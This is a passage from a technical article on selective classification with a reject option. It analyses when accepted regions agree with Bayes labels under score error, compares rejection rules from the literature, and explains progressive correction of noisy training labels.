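With c = 0.25, the true margins of the four types of scan are 0.120, 0.029, −0.114 and −0.200. If ε = 0.01 and e = 0.03, the left set L(0.05) contains type A and the right set L(0.01) contains types A and B. The network accepts between 40% and 70% of the scans, depending on its errors on type B, and the region it accepts is pure. If ε = 0.04 and e = 0.10, the left set L(0.18) is empty, and coverage can be between 0 and 70%. The estimated margin of type A can then be between 0.04 and 0.20, so the network may reject even the clearest scans.

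A cut-off just above 2ε is sure to accept an input only if its true margin exceeds 4ε. No true margin exceeds c/(2 − c), so ε must be below c/(4(2 − c)) for even a certain label to be sure of acceptance. The table compares this limit with the one below which every input with an estimated margin of at least 0 gets its Bayes label:

| Rejection cost c | Largest true margin | ε must be below this to ensure that certain labels pass a cut-off of 2ε | ε must be below this for purity at e = 0 |
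|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.333 | 0.083 | no positive ε is enough |
| 0.30 | 0.176 | 0.044 | 0.059 |
| 0.10 | 0.053 | 0.013 | 0.105 |
| 0.05 | 0.026 | 0.006 | 0.115 |

A lower rejection cost makes a pure region easier to get but Chow's rule harder to match. At c = 0.05, a class that beats rejection has an estimated posterior of about 0.95 or more, so its true posterior stays above 1/2 even if the estimate has a large error. But the true margins of the inputs worth accepting all lie between 0 and 0.026, so a small error can move an input across that range.

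The nesting is a case of a more general result. In *Inverse set estimation and inversion of simultaneous confidence intervals*, Ren, Telschow and Schwartzman (2022) study regions where an unknown function reaches a given level, such as the part of North America where a climate model projects a rise in mean summer temperature of at least 2 °C. They start from a band that contains the function everywhere with, say, 95% probability. The inner set is where the band's lower limit reaches the level, and the outer set is where its upper limit does. They prove that the true region contains the inner set and lies within the outer set, at every level at once, with exactly the probability that the band contains the function everywhere.

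Here the function is the true margin and the band is the estimated margin plus or minus 2ε. At level 0, the result becomes

L̂(2ε) ⊂ L(0) ⊂ L̂(−2ε).

We cannot observe the middle set, which contains the inputs that Chow's rule would accept. The outer two sets depend only on the network's outputs and ε. If 55% of a large unlabelled sample falls in the first set and 75% in the last, the coverage of Chow's rule is roughly between those figures.

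Because the result holds for all levels at once, an operator can try several values of e on the data and keep the most convenient one without weakening the guarantee. Ren and colleagues designed their method partly to allow this, since even experts find it hard to justify a single threshold in advance.

The equality of the two probabilities also means that the nesting can hold at every cut-off only if the error is controlled at every input. Suppose the estimated margin at some x is too high by more than 2ε, and set e equal to that estimate. Then x belongs to L̂(e), but its true margin is below e − 2ε, so it lies outside L(e − 2ε) and the nesting fails. For one fixed cut-off the requirement is weaker, because errors do no harm at inputs whose margins are far from the cut-off. For example, a type A scan with a true margin of 0.120 can have its margin underestimated by 0.05 and still pass a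 cut-off of 0.03.

### Rejection costs above 1/2

With three or more classes, a rejection cost above 1/2 can make sense, but the theorem then fails. Suppose three classes have posteriors 0.45, 0.43 and 0.12, and c = 0.6, so the threshold is 0.4. A network estimates the posteriors as 0.43, 0.45 and 0.12. No estimate is off by more than ε = 0.02, and the estimate for the second class exceeds the threshold by 0.05, which is more than 2ε = 0.04, but the Bayes label is the first class. The counterexample still holds if all the numbers are divided by 2 − c = 1.4, as happens with a rejection class, because the margin and the error shrink by the same factor.

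The first step of the proof still works, since the second class's true posterior of 0.43 beats rejection at 0.40. The next step fails because the first class also beats rejection and the estimates have reversed the order of the two classes. Requiring a larger multiple of ε doesn't solve the problem. With posteriors of 0.499, 0.497 and 0.004, errors of 0.002 are enough to swap the first two classes, and the wrong one then beats rejection by 0.099, almost 25 times 2ε. To rule this out at c = 0.6, the margin over rejection has to exceed 0.1 + ε on the posterior scale. This amounts to requiring a posterior above 1/2, which excludes the extra inputs that c = 0.6 was meant to accept.

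Ramaswamy, Tewari and Agarwal (2015), in *Consistent Algorithms for Multiclass Classification with a Reject Option*, suspect that rejection costs c above 1/2 make the problem "fundamentally more difficult", because one then has to find the highest posterior. For three classes, each possible set of posteriors is a point in a triangle, which can be coloured by the output of Chow's rule. At c = 1/3, the three label regions sit in separate corners with rejection between them. At c = 1/2, they touch at three points, where two classes each have a posterior of 1/2. At c = 3/5, they share borders, and a small error near one of these borders can change one label directly to another instead of to a rejection.

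Such a swap matters little to an operator who wants to minimize expected loss, but a region that contains the input is not pure. In the first example, the network is wrong 57% of the time instead of 55%. In general, the posterior of the predicted class is at most 2ε below the best one. If every label is certain, so that all posteriors are 0 or 1, the problem disappears, because only one class can truly beat rejection.

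### The runner-up margin as a repair

The runner-up margin avoids the problem at any cost. Let k be the class with the highest estimated score, and suppose it leads every other class j by more than 2ε. Then

s_k(x) − s_j(x) ≥ ŝ_k(x) − ŝ_j(x) − 2ε > 0

for every j, so k is the Bayes label. In the counterexample, the estimated runner-up margin is 0.45 − 0.43 = 0.02, which is below 0.04, so the system rejects the input. For c above 1/2, one can therefore require both margins to exceed 2ε. The margin over rejection ensures that answering is worth its expected cost, and the runner-up margin ensures that the answer is the Bayes label.

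When c is at most 1/2, the second test is unnecessary, because if η_k exceeds 1 − c, every other posterior is below c and η_k leads the runner-up by more than 1 − 2c. At c = 0.3, the lead is more than 0.4.

With many classes, a margin over the runner-up alone only weakly limits how often observed labels contradict the classifier. If the true lead is g, each of the other K − 1 posteriors is at most η_k − g. The posteriors sum to 1, so η_k must be at least (1 + (K − 1)g)/K. For a lead of 0.3, this bound is 0.65 with two classes, 0.53 with three and 0.31 with a hundred. A region of inputs with a hundred possible labels can therefore be pure while the observed labels contradict the classifier 69% of the time. Limiting that error rate still requires the margin over rejection.

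In *Multiclass learning with margin*, Vigogna, Meanti and colleagues (2022) prove a similar result in a different geometry. They represent the K classes as the corners of a regular simplex (a triangle for three classes). The model outputs a point in the same space and predicts the class whose corner is closest to it in direction. Two such classifiers can disagree at x only if their outputs differ by at least √((K − 1)/(2K)) times the runner-up margin at x. They therefore agree if the margin is more than 2 times the error for two classes, 1.73 times for three, and close to 1.41 times for very many. These factors are not directly comparable with 2ε, because the error here is the distance between the two classifiers' outputs, which combines the errors in all coordinates. The bound is symmetric in the two classifiers, so it holds whether the margin is computed from the estimated scores or the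 true ones.

Vigogna and colleagues also assume that the share of inputs with a true runner-up margin of δ or less is at most a constant times δ^α. An input that fails the 2ε test has a true runner-up margin of at most 4ε, so the test rejects at most a constant times (4ε)^α of all inputs. Halving ε halves this limit if α = 1 and quarters it if α = 2. In the extreme case, where every input has a true runner-up margin of at least some fixed δ, the classifier gives the Bayes label everywhere once the scores are accurate enough, and purity requires no rejection.

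With some training losses, the gap between the top score and the runner-up can serve as a rejection score. Ramaswamy and colleagues analyse one such loss, due to Crammer and Singer. It is the larger of 0 and 1 + s′ − s, where s is the raw score of the observed label and s′ is the highest raw score among the other labels. If the top class has posterior p and leads all the others by g, with g between 0 and 1, the average loss is 1 + g(1 − 2p). This is smallest at g = 1 when p is above 1/2 and at g = 0 when p is below 1/2. Ramaswamy and colleagues reject when the lead is at or below a cut-off between 0 and 1, and they prove that this recovers Chow's rule for c = 1/2.

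With a cut-off of 1/2, any error in the lead smaller than 1/2 leaves the decision unchanged. If p varies continuously across inputs, the error cannot stay below 1/2 near the point where p crosses 1/2, because the best lead jumps from 0 to 1 there and a continuous function cannot stay within less than 1/2 of it on both sides. The condition therefore fails near that point, even though it seems far more forgiving than a margin of 0.1 between posteriors.

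### Two published definitions of a pure level set

Research on imperfect training labels uses pure level sets in a slightly different way. Zhang and colleagues treat two classes, 0 and 1, with η(x) the posterior of class 1. Their level set is

L(e) = {x : |η(x) − 1/2| ≥ e}.

The model f outputs 1 when its score is at least 1/2 and 0 otherwise, and purity again means agreement with the Bayes label.

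*Progressive Purification for Instance-Dependent Partial Label Learning* extends this to many classes. Its training examples come with several candidate labels, exactly one of which is correct. Let p(y|x) be the posterior of the correct label and p(o|x) the highest posterior among the other labels. The level set is

L(e) = {x : |p(y|x) − p(o|x)| ≥ e},

and it is pure for f if f gives the label y at every x in it. With two classes, the first definition with e = 0.2 and the second with e = 0.4 describe the same set.

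The absolute value in the second definition is a problem if labels are partly random. Among type B scans, 80% are 4s and 15% are 7s. A type B scan written as a 7 has p(y|x) − p(o|x) = 0.15 − 0.80, so its absolute margin is 0.65, the same as for one written as a 4. Taken literally, the definition with e = 0.5 would require f to output 7 on one scan and 4 on an identical one. The definition works only if y stands for the Bayes label, as the paper's proofs assume.

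Both papers prove purity with the same kind of argument as the theorem's. For two classes, the threshold of 1/2 is exact and only one score can be wrong, so if f is within a of η, f predicts the right class wherever η is more than a from 1/2. In the multiclass paper, an estimated lead of e + 2ε over another class implies a true lead of at least e. This is the nesting result for runner-up margins.

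Both papers define the level set by the true posterior η, which users can't see. Suppose L(0.2) is known to be pure for a two-class model f, and f gives a new scan the score 0.75. If the true posterior is 0.72, the scan belongs to L(0.2) and its label is right. If the true posterior is 0.45, the scan lies outside L(0.2) and its label is wrong, but the user sees 0.75 in both cases. But if f is within 0.05 of η everywhere, the true posterior is at least 0.70, so the scan must be in L(0.2). In general, if L(e) is pure for a two-class model f that is within a of η everywhere, the estimated set L̂(e + a) lies inside L(e), so it is pure too. With runner-up margins, the same is true of L̂(e + 2ε).

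The difference between the two sets also affects training methods that correct labels in a region assumed to be pure. Zhang and colleagues assume that the set defined by η is pure, but their algorithm relabels the examples whose model score f is at least e away from 1/2. With e = 0.2, an example with η = 0.72 and f = 0.69 is in the pure set but keeps its possibly wrong label. In the proof, they treat every label in the pure set as correct after this step, which is guaranteed only if the model's score also passes the cut-off for every example in the set.

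Fuchs and Kalinke (2025), in *Partial-Label Learning with Conformal Candidate Cleaning*, restate the multiclass definition with estimated scores, so that membership can be checked. They show that the top score in such a set is at least e/2. It is also at least e, because it leads the second score by e and no score is negative. They describe the original method's threshold as heuristic. The original method's proof gives a valid threshold only if the uniform error is known, and in practice users tune the threshold instead.

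Fuchs and Kalinke set their threshold using held-out examples that the model itself labels. Their result concerns the probability, averaged over inputs, that a set of retained labels contains the most probable one, so it does not establish purity. It also depends on constants that they cannot calculate, so their algorithm uses the average total score that the model gives to labels outside the candidate set instead.

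## What estimation error does to a pure region

The purity theorem assumes a limit on the score error at every input. Training rarely guarantees one, because it only lowers the average loss. If only the average error is known to be small, some accepted inputs can get wrong labels. The cut-off e limits how many, but raising it does not always make the accepted region purer.

### Small on average, large somewhere

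Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, trained a network on 1,000 exact values of a function of one variable. The network's average error was 0.0028, but its largest was 0.19, almost 70 times as large.

They also prove that closing this gap can take more data than anyone could collect. Suppose the unknown function is itself a ReLU neural network of known size, and a learner can ask for its exact value at any points. The number of points needed to guarantee a small error at every input, for every such function, grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions and layers. With 15 dimensions, seven layers, weights of at most 2 and an allowed error of 1/1024, their formula gives about 10^160 points. If a small average squared error is enough, the number of points only has to grow polynomially with the dimension.

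A classifier's task is harder in one way, because it learns from random labels rather than the posteriors. But the result is about the worst function in a large family, and a simpler family can be much easier. For example, ten exact values determine any polynomial of degree nine in one variable.

### How many accepted inputs can have a wrong label

The purity theorem's proof uses only the errors at a single input, so it still applies at inputs with small errors when the uniform error is large. Let Δ(x) be the largest error in any output at x, including the rejection output. Suppose c is at most 1/2 and the classifier accepts x with an estimated margin over rejection of at least e. If Δ(x) is below e/2, the margin is more than 2Δ(x), so the classifier gives the Bayes label. If it gives any other label, Δ(x) must therefore be at least e/2.

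Markov's inequality limits how common such errors are. If the average of Δ is m, then Δ can be t or more on at most a share m/t of inputs, because otherwise these inputs alone would push the average above m. With t = e/2,

share of inputs accepted with a non-Bayes label ≤ 2·E[Δ]/e.

For a mean error of 0.01 and e = 0.1, the bound is 20% of all inputs. Dividing by coverage gives the bound as a share of accepted inputs, which is 25% at 80% coverage and 50% at 40% coverage. At 20% coverage or less, the bound is at least 100% and therefore useless.

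A rejection cost below 1/2 tightens the bound. A non-Bayes label has a posterior below 1/2, so its true score is below the rejection score by at least (1 − 2c)/(2(2 − c)). The errors must make up this deficit as well as the margin e, which requires

Δ(x) ≥ e/2 + (1 − 2c)/(4(2 − c)).

At c = 0.3 and e = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.109, so the limit falls from 20% to 9.2% of all inputs.

Knowing the average squared error helps more. If the root-mean-square error is 0.01, the average of Δ² is 0.0001, and the same argument applied to squares gives a limit of 0.0001/0.05² = 4%. With c = 0.3, the limit is 0.8%. Cross-entropy training controls the squared error, because Pinsker's inequality implies that the average of Δ² is at most the excess surrogate loss divided by 2(2 − c). At c = 0.3, an excess loss of 0.00034 is enough to keep the root-mean-square error at or below 0.01. But the excess can't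 be calculated from a test set, because the lowest possible loss is unknown.

The network that swaps the scores of 1 and 7 on a few type A scans shows how loose the bound can be. At c = 0.25, its error is 0.53 on 0.5% of all inputs and zero elsewhere, so its average error is 0.0027. With e = 0.1, the first bound allows wrong labels on 5.3% of all inputs, about ten times the true figure of 0.5%.

Raising e lowers the bound in proportion to 1/e, but coverage can fall faster. Suppose an operator with a mean error of 0.01 and c = 0.3 raises e from 0.10 to 0.17, and coverage drops from 80% to 20%. The bound falls from 20% to 11.8% of all inputs, but as a share of accepted inputs it rises from 25% to 59%.

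### Smoothness and little mass near the threshold

One way to recover a uniform bound is to assume that the posteriors change gradually. Shekhar, Ghavamzadeh and Javidi (2019), in *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate*, assume for two classes that |η(x) − η(z)| is at most a constant times the distance between x and z raised to a power β between 0 and 1. They also assume the density of inputs is nowhere close to zero, so every part of the input space receives examples.

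Their estimator divides the input space into small cubes and averages the labels in each. Larger cubes reduce the error from random labels because they hold more examples, but they increase the error from variation in the posterior within each cube. With the best cube size, the error at every input is of order n^(−β/(2β + D)) for n labelled examples in D dimensions, ignoring logarithms. If β = 1, halving the uniform error takes 16 times as many labels in two dimensions and about four million times as many in 20, and a digit scan of 28 × 28 pixels has 784 dimensions.

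A second assumption, the margin condition, limits the share of inputs whose posterior is within t of the rejection threshold to a constant times t^ρ, much as Vigogna and colleagues limit small runner-up margins. This bounds how many inputs the score error can put on the wrong side of a known threshold, though it doesn't reduce the error itself. If the error is uniformly at most ε, only inputs whose posterior is within ε of that threshold can be misplaced. Smoothness therefore helps establish purity, while the margin condition helps show that the rule accepts nearly the right inputs.

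Denis, Hebiri and colleagues (2022), in *Active learning algorithm through the lens of rejection arguments*, use such assumptions to obtain a region without mistakes. In active learning, the algorithm chooses which examples to have labelled. Their algorithm starts with a few labels from the whole input space and estimates the posteriors of two classes. It then samples new labels only among the inputs with the lowest scores, where the score is the larger of the two estimated posteriors. It repeats this until the label budget runs out.

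They prove that, with high probability, the classifier agrees with the Bayes label on every input it does not reject. This follows from the two-class case of the purity theorem, because every accepted input has a score above 1/2 plus the uniform error.

The uniform error, t, is unknown, so the algorithm controls the share of inputs it sets aside rather than setting the cut-off directly. Denis and colleagues assume that the true scores have a density of at most C, which is a form of the margin condition. Then at most a share 3Ct of inputs has an estimated score of 1/2 + t or less. If the algorithm sets aside at least a share 3Ct, the cut-off must be at least 1/2 + t.

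Denis and colleagues' proof uses a very cautious rule. The share it sets aside at each step is log(N/δ) · log(N) · M^(−1/(2 + d)), capped at 1, where N is the label budget, δ the allowed failure probability, d the number of dimensions and M the nominal sample size of the previous step. With 5,000 labels and two dimensions, as in their synthetic tests, the uncapped value never falls below 9, so the algorithm would set aside every input at every step and the guaranteed region would be empty. In their experiments, they instead reduce the share by 5% per step, which often improves accuracy, but the proof does not cover this.

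### Overconfidence and ranking errors

A network is overconfident if its scores are higher than its actual chance of being right. Training can cause this. If a type B scan appears once in the training data with the label 4, the cross-entropy loss on that example is lowest when the score for 4 is 1, although the true posterior is 0.80. A flexible network can learn such scores, which makes its estimated margins too large.

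Recalibration adjusts a classifier's scores after training. A common method, temperature scaling, divides all raw scores by a constant chosen on held-out data. This can improve their calibration, but it does little to change which inputs the classifier accepts first. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, therefore separate ranking error from the other reasons a selective classifier falls short of an ideal one, such as noisy labels or a weak model. At a given coverage, the ranking error is the accuracy on the inputs the classifier is most likely to label correctly minus the accuracy on the inputs it accepts.

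For example, suppose a network gives the Bayes label on every scan but is more confident on type C than on type B. At 60% coverage, it accepts types A and C and is right 82.3% of the time. Accepting all type A scans and enough type B scans to reach the same coverage would make it right 90.7% of the time, so the ranking error is 8.4 percentage points. The accepted region is still pure. Ranking errors make a region impure only if the network gives non-Bayes labels to some inputs ranked above the cut-off.

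A model with low calibration error can still fail to rank its correct predictions above its wrong ones, just as the perfectly calibrated predictor with a confidence of 0.9 could not pick out the tenth of inputs it got wrong. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy. *Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification* (2026) describes a similar failure in trained models, where uniformly low confidence makes the calibration error look small. Conversely, *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of sentiment analysis, explains that a score can rank errors usefully without being calibrated.

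Recalibration can help an operator choose e, but it cannot make the classifier reject a confidently wrong input without also rejecting the correctly classified inputs ranked below it.

### When a higher threshold makes things worse

Let a < b be two thresholds. The accuracy above a is a weighted average of the accuracy above b and the accuracy in the band between them. Raising the threshold from a to b therefore lowers accuracy exactly when the band is more accurate than the inputs above b. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, uses this to prove that accuracy never falls as the threshold rises if and only if no such band exists. One can check this condition on held-out data. The same argument applies to the share of accepted inputs that get the Bayes label.

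Accuracy and purity can also move in opposite directions. At e = 0 and c = 0.25, the network that swaps 1 and 7 accepts types A and B. Among the accepted scans, 0.7% get a non-Bayes label, and the selective risk, the share whose label differs from the observed one, is 11.5%. Raising e to 0.1 removes type B, to which the network always gives the Bayes label. The share of non-Bayes labels then rises to 1.25% while selective risk falls to 5.2%, so an operator who watches only the error rate would miss the loss of purity.

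*Curating Merchant-Matching Training Data with Two Confidence-Gated Local LLM Judges* (Huang, Pei and Wang, 2026) reports a reversal in a commercial task. Payment records often contain garbled merchant names, and the task is to match each record to one of about 20 candidate merchants or declare that none fits. The researchers replayed the outputs of two language models, Muse Glimmer 30B and Gemma 4 31B, on 2,000 expert-labelled records, 696 of which had no correct candidate.

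The system keeps a label only if both models agree. It assigns a merchant if both choose the same one with confidence at or above a first cut-off, and "no match" if each model either declines to choose or chooses with confidence below a second cut-off. Huang and colleagues measure purity as the percentage of kept labels that match the experts', so this is purity for observed labels.

| First cut-off | Second cut-off | Wrong merchants | Wrong "no match" labels | Purity for observed labels | Coverage |
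|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 12 | 46 | 96.77% | 89.7% |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 11 | 46 | 96.82% | 89.7% |
| 0.86 | 0.86 | 5 | 86 | 94.64% | 84.8% |
| 0.86 | 0.80 | 5 | 46 | 96.88% | 81.7% |

Raising both cut-offs from 0.80 to 0.86 removes six wrong merchants but adds 40 wrong "no match" labels. The purity of the "no match" labels falls from 93.38% at a second cut-off of 0.80 to 88.55% at 0.90. The rule treats low confidence in a match as evidence that no match exists, so a higher second cut-off turns correct but low-confidence choices into false "no match" labels. Treating every rejected scan in the digit example as "not a digit" would be the same mistake.

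As expected, the purity of the merchant labels rises with their cut-off, from 98.91% at 0.70 to 99.47% at 0.86 and 99.79% at 0.95, with small reversals in between. But with the second cut-off fixed at 0.80, raising the first from 0.86 to 0.95 lowers total purity from 96.88% to 95.96%, because the cleaner merchant labels become a smaller share of what remains. The researchers chose the models and prompts on the same 2,000 records, so the exact percentages may not carry over to new data.

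Sometimes the confidence signal itself points the wrong way. Cacioli (2026), in *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals*, gave 20 language models 524 questions each and asked them whether they would keep or withdraw each answer and whether they would bet on it. The two replies give a confidence score with four levels. The table shows accuracy when the system keeps only the most confident answers:

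| Model | All answers | Top 30% | Top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.7% | 98.7% | not reported |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85.3% | 55.1% | 11.3% |

DeepSeek-R1 kept only 18.1% of its answers, and about a quarter of those were right, whereas 98.6% of the answers it withdrew were right. Its score is still very informative, because a correct answer has only a 0.03 chance of scoring higher than a wrong one. Reversing the order would raise that chance to 0.97, compared with 0.72 for Sonnet 4.6, but one needs labelled answers to find out that the order is reversed. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 96.6% of its answers, and these were no more accurate than the ones it withdrew, so a threshold gains almost nothing.

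Small samples can also produce reversals. In *Finding Errors Is Not Enough*, withholding a moderate share of low-confidence predictions often improves the results on the rest, but withholding a large share gives unstable results in small or unbalanced subsets. Because real reversals are possible too, certifying an error target with held-out labels at one threshold does not certify it at every higher threshold. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) develops a method for this case.

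### Rejecting where data are scarce

A top posterior can be low because the labels are random or because the classifier has seen too little data. Only the lack of data threatens purity. In *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, Franc and Paplham (2025) build a rule that rejects only for that reason.

They use a Bayesian model, which keeps many possible sets of posteriors and gives each a probability based on a prior and the training data. The classifier averages these posteriors and outputs the label with the highest average. The total uncertainty is 1 minus that highest average. The epistemic uncertainty is the expected regret, meaning how much more often the label would be wrong than the Bayes label. For ordinary classification errors, it is

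E(x) = average over models of (the top posterior at x) − top averaged posterior at x.

The rule rejects x if the regret E(x) exceeds a chosen threshold. Suppose every plausible model gives an input the posteriors 0.55 and 0.45. The total uncertainty is 0.45, but the regret is 0 because all models agree on the best label. For a second input, the posteriors are 0.95 and 0.05 with probability 0.6, and reversed with probability 0.4. The average for the first class is 0.59, so the total uncertainty is 0.41 and the regret is 0.95 − 0.59 = 0.36. The epistemic rule accepts the first input first, whereas a threshold on total uncertainty would first accept the second, although its predicted label has a 40% chance of not being the Bayes label.

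Franc and Paplham prove that this rule minimises the expected sum of regret and rejection costs, averaged over the prior, the training data and the inputs. This does not guarantee purity, but it implies a limited form of it. If the Bayes label leads every other label by at least g in all plausible models, every non-Bayes label has a regret of at least g, so the probability that the chosen label is not the Bayes label is at most E(x)/g. With a rejection cost of 0.01 and g = 0.2, this probability is at most 5% for each accepted label. The bound is not useful if g can be close to zero, and the probabilities are only as accurate as the prior and the model.

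The rule does not limit selective risk either. It would accept type D scans once there was enough data to show that 7 is the best guess, and 60% of these answers would not match the observed labels. Franc and Paplham tested the rule only on simulated regression problems, where they could calculate the uncertainties exactly. The rule had the lowest regret across coverage levels at every training-set size, though with little data it was almost tied with the rule based on total uncertainty. With neural networks, the uncertainties would have to be approximated.

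### Learning the accepted regions directly

The other approach avoids estimating posteriors. In *Selective Classification via One-Sided Prediction*, Gangrade, Kag and Saligrama (2020) look for the largest region S_k for each class k, subject to S_k containing few inputs with any other label. The classifier outputs k inside S_k and rejects inputs outside every region. The regions should not overlap, but the researchers drop this condition so they can solve for each class separately, then assign any overlap to one of the classes.

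In one of their examples, inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the probability of label 1 at x is x itself. If the rule may misclassify at most a share ε of all inputs, the best rule assigns label 1 to x above 1 − √ε, assigns label 2 to x up to √ε, and rejects the rest. With ε = 0.01, coverage is 20%. The selective risk, which is the error rate among accepted inputs, is 0.01/0.20 = 5%, because ε limits errors as a share of all inputs.

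Gangrade and colleagues prove that dropping the no-overlap condition lowers coverage by at most 2ε. With n training examples, the error limit rises above ε by a term that shrinks like 1/√n, and coverage falls by a similar term. This guarantee requires a family of regions with finite VC dimension, a measure of how complicated the regions can be, but it doesn't require smoothness or accurate scores.

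The guarantee is an average, but it also limits impurity. A non-Bayes label has a posterior below 1/2, so it is wrong more than half the time. If the classifier errs on at most a share ε of all inputs, it can give non-Bayes labels to at most 2ε of them. With ε = 0.01, that is 2% of all inputs, or 3.3% of accepted ones at 60% coverage. Likewise, a selective risk of r limits the impure share of any accepted region to 2r. This limit can be far above the true share when labels are noisy. Types A and B have a selective risk of 10.9% even with perfect Bayes labels, so the limit is 21.8% although the true impure share is zero.

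Gangrade and colleagues trained one neural network with a softmax output per class, using penalties that limit the errors for each class. The network accepts an input if its top output passes a threshold, which is the same for every class and was chosen on held-out data. At a target error of 0.5%, coverage was more than four percentage points higher than with the best earlier methods on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of cats and dogs. The gain was smaller on images of house numbers. When the classifier had to label every input, an ordinary network was best. The finite-sample bounds do not directly cover the networks Gangrade and colleagues trained, because these minimise a substitute loss instead of the error counts in the theorem.

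## Enlarging a small pure region when training labels are noisy

A small score error helps only if the scores estimate the right posterior. When some training labels are wrong, the network learns the posterior of the recorded label, which can favour a different class. Suppose every scan is a 1 or a 7, and a clerk records 30% of all 7s as 1s and 10% of all 1s as 7s. If η is the clean posterior of 7, the recorded label is 7 with probability

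0.7η + 0.1(1 − η) = 0.6η + 0.1.

A scan with η = 0.6 is labeled 7 only 46% of the time, so a network that learned the recorded labels perfectly would output 1.

### Correcting labels in one step

A network trained on noisy labels can still give the right label when its score is confident. In the clerk's data, a recorded posterior of 0.4 corresponds to η = 1/2, so a network that learns the recorded posterior exactly errs only where that posterior is between 0.4 and 0.5. In general, let a and b be the two label error rates, with a + b < 1. The network gives the clean Bayes label wherever the recorded posterior is more than |a − b|/2 away from 1/2. If its scores are uniformly within ε of the recorded posterior, accepting only scores more than |a − b|/2 + ε away from 1/2 makes the accepted region pure. For the clerk's data with ε = 0.03, this distance is 0.13.

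*Error-Bounded Correction of Noisy Labels* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2020) uses the same relation to correct training labels. The method replaces a recorded label if the network's score for it is below (1 − |a − b|)/2, which is 0.4 here. The paper proves that this rarely replaces a label that was already the Bayes label, and can do so only if η is within ε/(1 − a − b) of 1/2, or 0.05 in the example. Noise magnifies score errors because they are divided by 1 − a − b. If the clerk mislabeled 45% of each digit, an error of 0.03 in the scores would become an error of 0.3 in η.

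This proof assumes that the clerk is equally likely to mislabel any 7, however clear it is. In practice, people mislabel ambiguous images more often than clear ones.

### Relabelling from the most confident inputs outwards

Progressive label correction, the method of Zhang and colleagues, allows the error rate to vary from input to input. Let f(x) be the network's score for one of two classes. The algorithm has four steps:

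1. Train the network on the recorded labels, but stop before it starts to memorise the wrong ones.
2. Choose a high threshold θ, such as 0.4. For every training input with |f(x) − 1/2| ≥ θ, replace the recorded label with the network's own.
3. Retrain the network on the new labels, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until no label changes.
4. Lower θ slightly and return to step 2, until θ reaches a final value.

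With more than two classes, the algorithm relabels an input if the top score exceeds the recorded label's score by a large enough margin. This condition is weaker than requiring the same margin over the second-highest score. For example, if the scores are 0.48, 0.46 and 0.06 and the recorded label is the third class, the margin is 0.42, so the algorithm switches the label to the first class even though the second class scores almost as high. The theory covers only two classes.

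The theory makes four assumptions. First, recording errors must become rare far from the decision boundary. If η(x) is at least 1/2 + t₀, the chance that the recorder flips a label of the likelier class must be at most

A(1 − η(x))^(1+κ)

for some positive constants A and κ, and the mirror image must hold below 1/2 − t₀. With A = κ = 1 and t₀ = 0.25, the error rate can be at most 1% at η = 0.9 and 6.25% at η = 0.75. Between 0.25 and 0.75, the recorder may flip every label.

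Next, wrong labels at confident inputs must limit the score error at less confident ones:

|f(x) − η(x)| ≤ α·W(x) + ε₀.

Here W(x) is the fraction of recorded labels that differ from the Bayes label, among inputs whose posterior is at least as far from 1/2 as the posterior at x. The constant α measures how strongly wrong labels distort the scores, and ε₀ is the error that remains when W(x) = 0. Zhang and colleagues write ε₀ as ε, but it is not the uniform error, which can be much larger.

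The theory also assumes that inputs occur at every distance |η(x) − 1/2| from the boundary. The density of this distance must lie between two positive bounds, g_min and g_max, whose ratio is ℓ = g_max/g_min. The digit machine with four types of scan violates this condition, as does any problem in which every label is certain.

Finally, the data must be unlimited, so that each round of training finds the best function in the model family. Zhang and colleagues leave finite samples to future work.

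### Why the region grows and where it stops

The process needs a pure region to start from. If |η(x) − 1/2| is at least e₀, a recorded label can differ from the Bayes label because the clean label is itself random, which has probability at most 1/2 − e₀, or because the recorder flipped it. If A is not too large, the chance of a flip is also at most 1/2 − e₀. The score error is then at most α(1 − 2e₀) + ε₀. This is no more than e₀, so the network's label is right, if

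e₀ ≥ (α + ε₀)/(1 + 2α) and e₀ ≥ t₀.

Now suppose that L(e), the set of inputs with |η(x) − 1/2| ≥ e, is pure, and that the algorithm has given every input in it the Bayes label. Widen the set slightly to L(e − γ). Wrong labels can occur only in the new band between e − γ and e. The band contains at most a share g_max·γ of all inputs, and the set as a whole contains at least g_min·(1/2 − e), so the share of wrong labels in the wider set is at most ℓγ/(1/2 − e). Choosing

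γ = 2ε₀(1/2 − e)/(αℓ)

limits this share to 2ε₀/α, and the score error to α·2ε₀/α + ε₀ = 3ε₀. As long as e − γ is above 3ε₀, the retrained network gives the Bayes label throughout the wider set. The correct labels in the old region outnumber any wrong ones in the band, so the network learns the right answer there too.

Zhang and colleagues let γ be anywhere between half this value and the full value. Therefore 1/2 − e, which measures the size of the pure region, grows by a factor of at least 1 + ε₀/(αℓ) in each round. Growth stops near e = 3ε₀ because an error of 3ε₀ can put the score of a less confident input on the wrong side of 1/2. Smaller steps would let in fewer wrong labels per round and bring the limit closer to ε₀, but would take more rounds.

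The table shows the result for α = 0.5, g_min = 1.5 and g_max = 3, if t₀ is at most 0.25:

| ε₀ | Pure region starts at e = | Growth stops at e = | Rounds at the slowest guaranteed growth | Largest share of inputs left with a possible non-Bayes label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.275 | 0.150 | 10 | 45% |
| 0.02 | 0.260 | 0.060 | 31 | 18% |
| 0.005 | 0.253 | 0.015 | 135 | 4.5% |

The last column is 3·g_max·ε₀, the bound in Zhang and colleagues' main theorem. The bound applies to all inputs, but the proof also shows that any errors lie within 3ε₀ of the boundary. A better model gets closer to the boundary, but its guaranteed rate is slower because the proof allows fewer wrong labels per round.

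The proof depends most on the assumption about score errors, which a very flexible network can violate because it can learn each input's recorded label separately. If most labels near the boundary were flipped, the network would learn the flipped labels there, even if the labels elsewhere were clean. The assumption therefore requires a model that extends patterns from confident inputs to less confident ones, which is also why the algorithm stops the first step early.

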